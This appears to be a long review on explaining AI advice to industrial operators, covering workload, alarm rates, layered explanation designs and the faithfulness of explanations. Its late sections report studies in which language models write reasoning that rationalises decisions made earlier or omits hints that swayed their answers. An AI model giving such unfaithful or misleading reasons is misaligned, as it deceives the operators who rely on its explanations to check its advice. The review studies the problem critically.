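In the study by Chu and colleagues, doctors found the decision tree easiest, while the flowchart was the slowest and most demanding format. Yet the doctors were right in 96 to 97 per cent of cases with every format. They had only three diagnoses to choose from, so the test may have been too easy to show a difference in accuracy. Every condition included an explanation, so the results can't show how much workload explanations add compared with having none.

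The times in the right-hand columns show that the decision tree was the fastest format with a reliable AI but took almost as long as the flowchart with a less reliable one. A plant that tested its display only while the AI was working well could therefore pick a format that becomes slow when operators have most to check. The doctors also took 14 seconds longer per case with the less reliable AI but did not rate the work as significantly more demanding, so here too the ratings did not match the times.

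Highlighted text was the most popular format, preferred by eight of the 22 doctors. They also trusted it most, although they found it more demanding than the tree or the table.

The study of the optimisation algorithm found little difference between formats. The contrast with the medical study may be partly because each doctor rated all four formats, which makes small differences easier to detect. The formats in the medical study also differed in how much of the diagnostic process people had to trace themselves, and tracing a flowchart with many branches takes effort.

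### Three operators on a press line

Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, concludes that operators in car manufacturing work harder to make sense of unexplained AI warnings, and that explanations make their trust more balanced. The study has a relevant design and addresses the lack of evidence from production, but it is far too small to support a general conclusion.

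Three experienced press-line operators used a simulated control panel with an AI trained on a month of data from a large hydraulic press, including oil temperature, vibration and piston pressure. Each operator dealt with four faults twice. One version of the panel showed only warnings and error codes, while the other also showed the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended repair.

Apak measured response time, accuracy, trust and NASA-TLX workload, but reports no scores for any of them. The findings are general descriptions, for example that operators "exerted more effort" with the unexplained warnings. A table in the paper rates workload as medium for manual work, high for current AI and low for explainable AI. These ratings are part of a conceptual comparison, not measurements, and the table's last column describes an "ideal scenario".

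Even with scores, the comparison would be hard to interpret. The operators faced the same faults with both panels, so they may have remembered the answers the second time. The fuller panel also recommended a repair, which could have saved effort even if nobody read the explanation. According to the abstract, more automation also lowered workload but made operators slower and less accurate in unusual situations. The experiment could not establish this because it compared two displays without varying the automation separately.

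Apak acknowledges that the study is exploratory and that its findings do not generalise. It is mainly useful as a plan for a larger study, which would need a few dozen operators, a random order of panels, different but equally hard faults on each panel, and the same repair advice on both panels.

### Why the results disagree

Explanations can save work as well as create it. As *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* points out, a machine that gives the cause of a problem spares people from guessing, but a long description takes effort to process. Whether the total goes up or down depends on what the operator would have done without the explanation:

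time added = reading time − (chance of searching without it × search time)

Suppose the AI on a distillation column recommends more steam. To check this, an operator looks up the pressure difference, the feed analysis and the maintenance log on three screens, which takes 40 seconds. An explanation that includes all three takes ten seconds to read. If operators would otherwise check half of all recommendations, the explanation saves an average of ten seconds per recommendation (10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10). If they would check only one in five, it adds two seconds (10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2). These figures are invented, but they show why the same display could reduce the workload of a crew that often checks recommendations but increase it for a crew that rarely does.

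This fits several of the experiments. At Siemens, the heatmap replaced a search of the whole board, and workers took no longer with it. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to save little effort on tasks that people can easily do themselves. A doctor who has to read a flowchart as well as the patient's file saves less effort.

The location of the explanation may matter too. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays and the difficulty of monitoring an agent and a process at the same time both contributed to the poor result in the third nuclear experiment. But crews did well in the first two experiments, which also included some dedicated displays for controllers and programs, so separate displays are unlikely to be the whole reason.

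People who set their own pace can spread the extra reading over more time. On a moving line, they have to read faster, skip the explanation or spend less time on the product, so concise wording matters more. In research on breast-cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) identifies short, visually clear and relevant explanations as the most promising for reducing mental load, and warns that too much detail can increase it.

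The students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reported slightly less workload with high transparency, but they had only one task. In an earlier experiment by members of the same research group, people had other work to do at the same time, and transparency changed neither their workload nor their decision times. Both experiments were far less demanding than a control room during a plant upset, when an operator may face a dozen alarms at once.

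### How many alarms can an operator handle?

The main guidance on this question is EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Its fourth edition was published in November 2024 (EEMUA, 2024). The American standard ISA 18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 are both aligned with it, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The current edition of IEC 62682 is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC, 2022).

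Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical targets for one operator, together with limits beyond which a plant should act:

| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
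| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |

At the target of 12 alarms an hour, the operator gets one every five minutes. If each came with an explanation that took 30 seconds to read, the operator would spend six minutes of every hour reading, or nine minutes at the action limit of 18 alarms. That may be acceptable on a quiet shift, but the operator also has to investigate and respond to each alarm.

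Alarms come in bursts, so the average alarm rate is a poor guide to how long an explanation should be. A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods, so a control room can meet the 1 per cent target and still have ten periods a week with more than ten alarms each. If 20 alarms arrived in ten minutes, reading a 30-second explanation for each would take the whole period and leave the operator no time to act when the plant most needs attention.

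Engineers can measure alarm rates separately for steady operation and upsets. *EEMUA 191 implications of revision 3 on KPIs* reports that the previous edition of the guidance used the average alarm rate for steady operation. For upsets, it took the worst ten minutes of each day and averaged them over a month. The second figure is a better guide to how much an operator could read during an upset. If the worst ten minutes typically bring 15 alarms, the operator has 40 seconds for each, including the time to respond.

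Warnings from an AI should count towards the same total, since the operator has to deal with them too. The invented web-break alarm on the paper machine went off about 109 times in four weeks, or about four times a day, which is easily manageable. But 20 such models, each watching for a different fault, would produce about 78 warnings a day, more than a quarter of the operator's daily target.

Many plants already have far more alarms than the targets allow. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting the recommendations may require a plant to cut its alarms to about a tenth. Such a plant would probably gain more from removing useless alarms than from explaining them.

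### A time budget for 200 boards

A simple calculation can show whether operators have time for a deeper explanation. This example uses the Siemens experiment's 200 circuit boards, 35-minute limit and pace of about five seconds per board, and adds a hypothetical written explanation that takes six seconds to read.

Looking at the boards takes 1,000 of the inspector's 2,100 seconds, which leaves 1,100. Reading an explanation for every board would take 1,200, so the inspector would run out of time after about 190 boards.

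The system could instead explain only the boards that the AI flags as defective. The Siemens AI flagged 29, and six seconds for each comes to 174 seconds. That fits easily, but the two defective boards that the AI missed would get no explanation. The inspector would see a good score without an explanation and might take that as reassurance.

The remaining time could go to doubtful cases. Explaining the 29 flagged boards and the 50 with the next-lowest scores would take 474 seconds and leave more than ten minutes. This would help with a defective board that scored just above the threshold, but not with one that the AI scored as perfect. Such a board needs a safeguard that does not depend on the AI's score, such as an electrical test.

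Inspectors need some of the spare time to take a second look, deal with a stuck board or rest their eyes, so reading shouldn't fill all of it. A schedule with no slack leaves them under constant time pressure, which is one of the six things NASA-TLX measures.

### When is reading worth the cost?

An explanation that fits into the shift may still not be worth reading. If its purpose is to catch wrong advice, reading pays when

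chance the advice is wrong × chance that reading reveals it × loss avoided > cost of reading

In an illustrative case, the AI is wrong 2.5 per cent of the time, reading the explanation reveals half of its mistakes, and each mistake would cost 200 euros. The expected benefit of reading is 0.025 × 0.5 × 200 = 2.50 euros. If reading takes a minute and the operator's time costs 60 euros an hour, the cost is 1 euro, so reading is worthwhile. If a mistake would cost only 20 euros, the benefit falls to 0.25 euros, and the operator should skip the explanation. Reading breaks even when a mistake would cost 80 euros.

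The result changes when the AI is less reliable. If it is wrong 20 per cent of the time during maintenance, the benefit of reading the explanation is 2 euros, even with a loss of 20 euros (0.2 × 0.5 × 20). An operator who always reads the explanation will therefore waste time when the AI is reliable, and one who never reads it will miss mistakes during maintenance.

People seem to make a rough version of this calculation themselves, as the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested. If they underestimate how often the AI is wrong, they will read too little of its explanations.

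Reading probably reveals fewer than the assumed half of the mistakes. In the vehicle experiment, the fuller display revealed only about one additional mistake in 100. At Siemens, the heatmap revealed about ten in 100, but that figure is based on only five boards. If the rate is 10 per cent instead of 50, the benefit in the 200-euro case falls from 2.50 euros to 0.50, which is less than the cost of reading.

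But the formula counts only the AI's errors, so it leaves out the main benefit in both experiments, where people accepted more correct advice. The Siemens heatmap prevented about one mistaken override for every 20 boards. If each override cost 20 euros, preventing them would be worth 1 euro per board (0.05 × 20). That alone would cover the cost of a one-minute explanation, and the heatmap took no extra time.

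The cost of reading also changes during a shift. A minute costs 1 euro when the operator has nothing more urgent to do, but 11 euros if a second alarm is waiting and each minute of delay spoils 10 euros' worth of benzene. Reading would then not be worth the cost even in the original 200-euro case, unless the explanation might show that the operator is about to make the second problem worse.

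## How can an interface vary the depth of its explanations?

An interface can show the same amount of explanation every time, let operators open more, choose the amount for them, or set it according to their role. In two experiments, letting people choose made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. They tended to open the details when a task looked hard, which is not always when the advice is wrong. A plant would probably do better with a short reason that is always visible and a second layer that opens automatically under conditions engineers set in advance.

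| Design | How it works | Cost in attention | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | Every message has the same parts | The same reading time for every message | Too long for routine advice, too short for a strange fault |
| Layers on demand | A short message, with more behind a click | Deciding whether to open it, then reading | The operator never opens the layer that would have revealed the mistake |
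| Set by the system | Software shows more when risk or uncertainty is high | Little for routine messages, more when the display changes | A short message looks like a guarantee |
| Set by role | A login or mode decides where the user starts | Little per message | The role doesn't fit the task at hand |

### Fixed depth

The Siemens heatmap always gave the same level of detail. This suits inspection, where people answer the same question about every board and can learn to read an unchanging display quickly. In process control, however, an explanation of fixed length has to cover both a small steam adjustment and a fault that nobody has seen before.

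Even so, it is hard to improve on a detailed fixed display. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments with the vehicle task, in which students accept or reject a decision aid's choice between two uninhabited vehicles. Students were more accurate, decided faster and reported less workload with a display that always showed the aid's reasoning than with one that always showed little. As before, they were more accurate because they accepted more of the aid's correct advice.

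### Layers that the operator opens

An interface can show more detail when the user asks for it, an approach called progressive disclosure. The idea goes back to the Xerox Star, an office computer from 1981, and *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) applies it to AI explanations. A user might first see a risk score with a short explanation and then ask for more. People explain things to each other in much the same way when the situation calls for it.

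Operators seem to like being able to open an explanation when they need it. According to the EXPLAIN Project, those who tried the power-plant dashboard from ABB and LEAG wanted it available on demand, not always visible. They rated feature importance as the most helpful part because it would help them send a field operator to the right place. The pulp operators had looked for reasons in the same kind of score and found it confusing. The content of the first layer should therefore suit the decision the operator has to make, as well as the amount of detail needed.

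With layered explanations, the operator has to decide to open a layer, but the clue that the advice is wrong may be inside it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. The aid was right on 80 per cent of missions. Each student did 50 missions with little detail, 50 with a lot, and 50 where they could choose. In the first experiment, students looked at each mission for six seconds and chose a display before they saw the advice. In the second, they started with little detail and could click for more at any time.

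Students chose the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it appeared without delay. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they had the choice than with either fixed display. Having the choice increased their reported workload in the first experiment but not in the second.

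In the first experiment, students also tended to choose the fuller display for missions they found harder. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. The stakes made no clear difference. Students chose the fuller display on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. If the aid is wrong on a mission that looks easy, many people will not open the display that reveals the error. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation To Individuals*, similarly warn that the control over automation that operators want may not match what they need.

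However, the students had little to gain from choosing well, because the fuller display did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either experiment. They were also beginners, and experienced operators may know better when to look. In an earlier study with a similar task, people who could request information did so on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate. The most a plant should expect from layered explanations may be that they save time without reducing accuracy.

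Showing the first page of an explanation by default can reduce the risk that nobody reads it. In a tutoring system described in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), users who saw the first page automatically paid it about as much attention as users who chose to open it.

Counting clicks is a poor way to tell whether a layer of explanation is useful. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for checking algorithms for unfairness, points out that curious and confused users both open many explanations. Some participants skipped the details altogether and returned to a general information page when they were unsure.

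### Depth set by risk and uncertainty

If people don't ask for more detail when the stakes are high, software could show it automatically. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes a framework for this based on two food-inspection systems. One checks trays of frozen seafood for size and weight, and the operator confirms each tray before the next. The other checks packages on a conveyor for an indicator that changes colour with the oxygen left inside. Its operator mostly watches and steps in only when something is wrong.

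The framework sorts inspection jobs by their rhythm (separate decisions or continuous watching) and their hazard. The depth then depends on the hazard and the model's confidence score, with suggested thresholds that each plant can adjust:

| Confidence score | Low or moderate hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Result and a few figures | Result and a few figures |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.90 | Subtle overlay, more on request | Full evidence, shown automatically |
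| 0.60 or below | Full evidence, shown automatically | Full evidence, shown automatically |

The full evidence consists of the location of the suspected defect, the measurements, notes on uncertainty and a log. The rhythm of the work affects how the screen presents this evidence. The screen for tray work puts it in a second layer and resets when the operator removes the tray. On the conveyor screen, only a high-confidence defect triggers a prominent alert. Borderline cases get a subtle cue, so that operators don't learn to ignore the alerts.

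Aharari presents prototypes of both screens and an evaluation plan, but no results. The same people would use the existing and the adaptive screens, and Aharari would compare their workload, response times, errors and trust.

The weak point of the table is its top row, where a high-confidence result gets the short explanation even when the hazard is high. Under the paper's own formula, explanation should increase with the hazard. Suppose a high-hazard line inspects 10,000 packages in a shift (the figures are invented). The model scores 9,500 of them above 0.90 and is wrong on 0.5 per cent of those, or about 48. It is wrong on 10 per cent of the other 500, or 50. Operators would then see about half of all mistakes without evidence, and would have the least reason to question them.

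Operators may also learn that the system shows evidence only when its confidence is low. A short message could then work like the "highly confident" label in the earlier vehicle experiment, which made students less likely to reject wrong advice.

Changes in depth may also disrupt how people read a display. In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the two fixed displays alternated at random, and the fuller one did not improve overall accuracy. In the second, each display had its own block of missions, and the results were closer to the benefit found in earlier work. The researchers suggest mixing the displays may have stopped students developing a consistent way to use the extra information. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiments also differed in other ways and the display changes were unrelated to risk, but it is a reason to keep every item in the same place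 when the depth changes.

Hazard and workload can also require opposite changes. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes explanations of two to three seconds when people are busy and longer ones when they are not. During a plant upset, the hazard is a reason to explain more, but the operator has less time to read. Postponing messages that can wait would probably be better than shortening all of them.

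### Depth set by role

An interface can also give each group of users its own version. Alt, Zahn and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Interaction in Industrial Robotics*, did this for software that uses AI to improve robot programs. Its Guided mode hides most technical settings and adds explanations in words, while its Expert mode shows everything. Twelve people familiar with robotics, eight of them new to AI, used the software to improve a program that fits a gear onto an axle.

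Participants could switch modes at any time, but only one did, out of curiosity. Alt and colleagues take this as a sign that people judged their own level well, and participants reported that they seldom felt restricted. But people may also simply stay with their first choice, and a study of 12 people is too small to rule that out. In a plant, staying with the first choice would be a problem whenever an operator met an unfamiliar fault.

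Language models can easily write a version of an explanation for each role, but the versions may not differ much. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), evaluators tried to tell whether explanations were written for AI experts, domain experts or people with no expertise. In the construction part of the study, they recognised 55 per cent of the explanations for domain experts, 44 per cent of those for AI experts and 37 per cent of those for non-experts. Random guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

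*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* describes a test of such explanations in manufacturing. A robot puts screws into holes at various angles, and a model predicts whether each attempt will succeed. The researchers stored linked facts about the tasks, data, models and existing explanations in a network called a knowledge graph. When someone asks a question, a language model finds a starting point in the graph, follows the links until it has enough information, and writes an answer.

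Twenty AI professionals rated eight answers for a "worker" and eight for a "developer". No factory workers took part. The researchers had checked the answers for errors beforehand, so the ratings covered only the presentation. Most ratings were in the middle or upper part of a five-point scale. The worker answers received more varied ratings than the developer answers, and their length ratings fell as the questions became more complex.

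Participants preferred to see a short summary first and found the long answers sometimes unnecessary and occasionally counterproductive. But the study did not measure their decisions or compare layered answers with full ones.

The EXPLAIN guidebook recommends that operators and engineers be able to adjust the level of detail, and that designers filter out features with little influence. It would then be best for a user's role to set only the initial level of detail. An engineer might start with the full record and an operator with a single line, but both could open everything. If their roles restricted what they could open, they may be unable to see the same evidence when discussing an alarm by phone.

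### What conversation adds and costs

A chat is also a kind of layered explanation, but the operator asks for the next layer in words. This helps operators who don't know which menu holds the answer, but it takes time to write the question, wait for the reply and read it.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measured this cost with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Everyone decided once alone and once after seeing its prediction, and most groups also received explanations:

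| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Chat with preset questions | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. A fifth group, whose chat was also meant to guide how they weighed the evidence, took 45 minutes and did no better. People with the agent rarely kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it, and they understood which features the AI relied on less well than the other groups with explanations did. If the times include instructions and questionnaires, they overstate how long each decision took. But the agent added 40 minutes over ten decisions, and if only a quarter of that went on the decisions themselves, it would still add a minute to each.

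These results also cast doubt on the drone-alert study by Nguyen and colleagues. All nine of its percentages for agreement, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are identical to those He and colleagues had already published for the prediction-only, dashboard and agent groups, although the studies had different tasks and participants. The test statistic of 38 for self-reliance also matches, and it is too large for 57 people but plausible for 306. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Unless Nguyen and colleagues can explain them, only the loan experiment should count as evidence on how chat affects reliance.

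Talking to an assistant is harder on a factory floor. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He et al., 2024) describes trials of four versions of an assistant with staff from two European detergent factories over two years. In the first trial, operators spoke through a headset to a researcher who played the assistant. Factory noise interfered, the headset became uncomfortable, and operators wanted shorter exchanges.

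The next version was text-only. It used live machine data and the operator's position to choose likely replies, such as an error code to confirm, and offered them as buttons. The buttons made the assistant easier to use. However, the position tracking needed cameras, and the researchers switched it off after one operator covered a camera with a sticker. The factory network also caused problems, and the assistant sometimes took 30 seconds to reply.

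Managers and operators also wanted different amounts of detail. Managers wanted detailed records of each problem and its solution, while operators wanted the shortest exchange that met their needs. These findings come from comments and observations, and the study did not measure whether the assistant improved production.

One version recommended line speeds and gave its reason in a sentence. For example, it might suggest going faster because the last canister was 123 grams over the weight threshold. The line stops if a canister is too light, so an operator can presumably tell from the extra weight that there is room to speed up. The sentence also gave the gap to the highest speed reached with that product. That record shows that a higher speed is possible, but not that it is wise on a given day. One operator pointed out that they always adjust to the product and the condition of the line.

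*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), an observational study of conversations with AI, warns that a general instruction to be concise could remove what people need to understand unfamiliar information. An instruction to explain everything could overload them. On a production line, buttons such as "Why now?", "What else could it be?" and "What if I wait?" could provide much of the benefit of a conversation without typing. Free-form chat suits an engineer at a desk better.

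### A furnace recommendation in three layers

In this invented example, a steel mill heats slabs in a furnace before rolling them. They should come out at about 1,200 °C. Colder steel takes more force to roll and can damage the mill, while overheating wastes gas and loses more metal to surface oxidation. The mill has slowed, so each slab now spends 170 minutes in the furnace instead of 150. The AI recommends a lower furnace temperature.

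The first layer is always visible beside the temperature setting and gives the recommendation and its reason in one line, such as "Lower furnace from 1,250 to 1,235 °C: slabs are staying in 20 minutes longer." According to the EXPLAIN guidebook, putting explanations inside the process display helps operators relate them to what they see, while a separate display can reduce confusion but competes for attention. The interface fills in a fixed template with plant data instead of using a language model, which could get the reason wrong.

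**Second layer, one tap away.** This takes about 20 seconds to read:

- **Evidence:** Slabs are leaving at 1,215 °C. The rolling force is 4 per cent below normal, which fits hot steel.
- **Other possible cause:** The exit sensor could be reading too high, but the rolling force makes this unlikely.
- **Expected result:** Slabs should leave at about 1,203 °C within 40 minutes.
- **Uncertainty:** In 46 of 50 similar cases, the forecast was within 10 °C.
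- **When to reverse it:** Return to 1,250 °C when the mill is back at full speed.

The **full record** contains every input with its time, the feature-importance scores, similar past cases with their logbook entries, the operator's decision and the temperature that followed. It also lists who developed the model, who labelled its training data and when it was last updated. The guidebook recommends this information for inspection systems. Few operators would need it during a shift, but an engineer investigating a bad batch might.

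The second layer opens by itself under any of these conditions:

| Trigger | Why one line isn't enough |
|---|---|
| The exit temperature and rolling force disagree | A sensor may be wrong |
| The change is over 25 °C, or the new setting is close to a safety limit | A mistake would be costly, however high the confidence score |
| The training data contains fewer than 20 similar cases | The confidence score may mean little |
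| The confidence score is below 80 per cent | The operator should consider other causes |
| The advice reverses a recommendation from the past hour | The operator needs to know what has changed |
| A random check selects one routine recommendation in 20 | Operators stay familiar with the evidence, and short messages don't come to mean "no need to check" |

The layer always opens in the same place, with the trigger at the top. Operators can close it, but only engineers can change the triggers. If more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes, the system holds back furnace recommendations unless a safety limit is at risk. Slabs heat slowly, so a short delay usually does little harm.

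Suppose the AI makes 24 recommendations in a shift and the second layer opens for five of them. If each first line takes four seconds to read and each second layer takes 20, the operator spends just over three minutes reading. If the interface showed both layers every time, reading them would take almost ten minutes.

The triggers matter most when the AI is wrong but its confidence score is high. Suppose reflected heat makes the exit sensor read 1,240 °C when the steel is at 1,190 °C. The AI recommends lowering the furnace by 20 °C, with a confidence score of 96 per cent. If depth depended only on confidence, the operator would see one plausible line. But the rolling force has risen by 6 per cent, which is consistent with cooler steel, so the interface opens the second layer and displays, "Exit temperature and rolling force do not match. Check the exit sensor before lowering the furnace."

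This works only because an engineer thought to compare the two readings. Without that trigger, the operator would have to notice the rolling force unprompted, and the random check would show the evidence only one time in 20.

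## Can operators rely on the explanation itself?

A clear, plausible explanation can still misrepresent how the system reached its output. Feature-importance scores become unreliable when sensor readings move together, as they often do in a plant, and even an accurate score doesn't show an operator what to change. The reasons language models give for their answers are somewhat informative but sometimes omit what determined the answer. Since people tend to accept plausible reasons without checking, operators will probably miss both problems unless the display gives them a way to check the explanation.

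### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. Suppose an inspection model rejects a casting because of a shadow in the corner of the photograph, but the heatmap explaining the rejection marks a real blowhole. The heatmap is unfaithful because the blowhole didn't cause the rejection, even though the defect is real. The inspector would conclude that the model recognises blowholes and might trust it to catch the next one, which it could miss if there is no shadow in the photograph.

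A faithful heatmap would have marked the shadow and exposed the bad reason. Faithfulness is therefore most useful when the model is wrong.

Developers often judge explanations by whether they make physical sense. Ahangar and colleagues did this for castings, metal surfaces and machine sounds, and found that the explanations matched known defects and faults. They did not measure the explanations' quality numerically or test them with users. The blowhole heatmap would also have passed this check, so a match with a real defect offers only limited reassurance.

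### Two thermometers that always agree

Imagine two thermometers side by side on one level of the distillation column. Normally both read 90 °C and the benzene contains 0.5 per cent toluene. Now both read 94 °C. Three models trained on the same records could make the same prediction in different ways:

| Model | Predicted toluene (%) | Result at 94 °C | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
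| 1 | 0.5 + 0.10 × (A − 90) | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.10 × (B − 90) | 0.9 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 + 0.05 × (A − 90) + 0.05 × (B − 90) | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

As long as the thermometers agree, the three models are equally accurate, and the training data gives no reason to prefer one. An operator with model 1 would see thermometer A as the whole reason for the forecast. If routine retraining then produced model 2, A would seem irrelevant, although nothing in the column had changed.

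Each score still accurately describes its own model, which is useful when an instrument fails. If thermometer A drifts to 98 °C while B stays at 90 °C, model 1 predicts 1.3 per cent toluene and model 2 predicts 0.5 per cent. An engineer who knows that model 1 relies entirely on A can tell which thermometer to check.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this problem has no full solution. When inputs are closely correlated, no ranking can include every input, be faithful to the model and stay stable under retraining at the same time. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the scores, which would rank A and B as tied.

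The tie is more stable, but it describes the group of models as a whole. If the plant runs only model 1, the tie hides that model's dependence on A. The plant could avoid this by averaging the models' predictions as well as their scores, so that the explanation and the forecast come from the same group.

Even for a single model, the scores depend on how they are calculated. To calculate a SHAP score, the software must estimate what the model would predict without a particular reading. One standard method ignores the other thermometer when it fills in the missing reading. For model 1, it gives A the full 0.4 and B nothing, which matches the formula. Another method infers the missing reading from the other thermometer's reading. B alone is then enough to predict 0.9 per cent, so each thermometer gets 0.2, although model 1 never uses B.

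The first method also has a drawback, because it runs the model on input combinations that rarely occur, such as A at 94 °C and B at 90 °C. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the scores from the two methods can differ by any factor, so a score means little unless the supplier states which method produced it.

Scores can also change from one run to the next. SHAP software usually fills in missing readings from a random sample of past data, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different sample can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. An operator who opened the same alarm twice could see two different rankings. Reusing the same sample would stop the ranking from changing, but it would not ensure that the sample was the right one.

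### A contribution is not a cause

Neither thermometer makes the benzene impure. Wrapping thermometer A in ice would lower model 1's prediction but leave the toluene in the product. The score of 0.4 shows what the model used, but the operator needs to know how changing the reflux or the steam would affect the purity.

Better scores would not close this gap. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) criticises how SHAP assigns values to groups of inputs and compares SHAP's scores with logic-based explanations, which identify a set of readings that is enough to guarantee the prediction. For model 1, such an explanation would be that the model predicts 0.9 per cent toluene whenever A reads 94 °C. That is certain, but it only describes the model, and the operator still doesn't know whether to add steam.

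A causal explanation needs other evidence, such as a deliberate change to the reflux while engineers watch the result, or a simulation based on the physics of the column. Ordinary records are a weak substitute because the operators' response to a problem can look like its cause. The display should at least keep the scores separate from causal explanations. Labelling a list of scores "Causes" would be misleading, so a more accurate heading is "Readings used for this forecast".

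### Reasons written by a language model

SHAP software calculates its scores from the model's behaviour. A language model instead generates its reasons as text, just as it generates the answer, so the reasons may not match the answer.

A model's written reasons may come after its decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning. From a model's internal activity, they could predict whether it would use a tool, in some cases before it had written anything. When they altered the internal signal, the decision flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

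An explanation seems more likely to reflect how a model reached its answer when the question is hard. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), two large models settled on their answers to easy recall questions long before their written reasoning showed it, but reasoned more genuinely through hard, multi-step questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. The explanation for a diagnosis that combines five readings may therefore deserve more credence than the explanation for a simple lookup, though neither paper tested industrial questions.

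Written explanations can also omit what influenced the model's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The 12 models, all with publicly available weights, acknowledged the hint in 40 to 90 per cent of these cases. Two models in an earlier study did so in only 25 and 39 per cent of cases. Based on a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 88 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 29 per cent of the final answers, which are what an operator would normally read.

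In one kind of hint, the user suggested the answer, and the models acknowledged this 54 per cent of the time. On a shift, an operator could easily type "Purity is falling, probably the feed again?", and the assistant could agree because of the suggestion but give the pressure difference as its reason. A neutral question would be safer. The exact percentages are uncertain, since different ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 13 points apart.

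There is also evidence in favour of written reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, most of them from 2025, answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

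gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were more informative than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. The observers were not people, so the gain for an operator could be larger or smaller.

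*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, while Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. The first study also found that one way of prompting made explanations more like human ones but less faithful. A supplier who adjusts the prompt until operators like the explanations could make them less faithful without noticing.

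### Wrong facts and wrong pages

An assistant may also give a false reason because it has the facts wrong. It might cite the manual for an older pump, or claim that the manual gives no torque for a bolt when it does. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found the second kind of error in small open models. When these models rejected an option on the grounds that a profile lacked a particular fact, the profile contained that fact about 32 per cent of the time.

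Leading models also vary widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. The same firm reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

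Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50 per cent, it gives 20 wrong answers. A model that also answers 60 correctly but has a rate of 4 per cent gives one or two. The test measures recall, so it doesn't show how often an assistant misreads a manual it has been given. The results are still a good reason to make an assistant answer "not in the manual" when it finds nothing, and to test whether it does.

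### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Links to manual pages and raw signals | The operator can see whether the source supports the statement | Whether the source influenced the answer |
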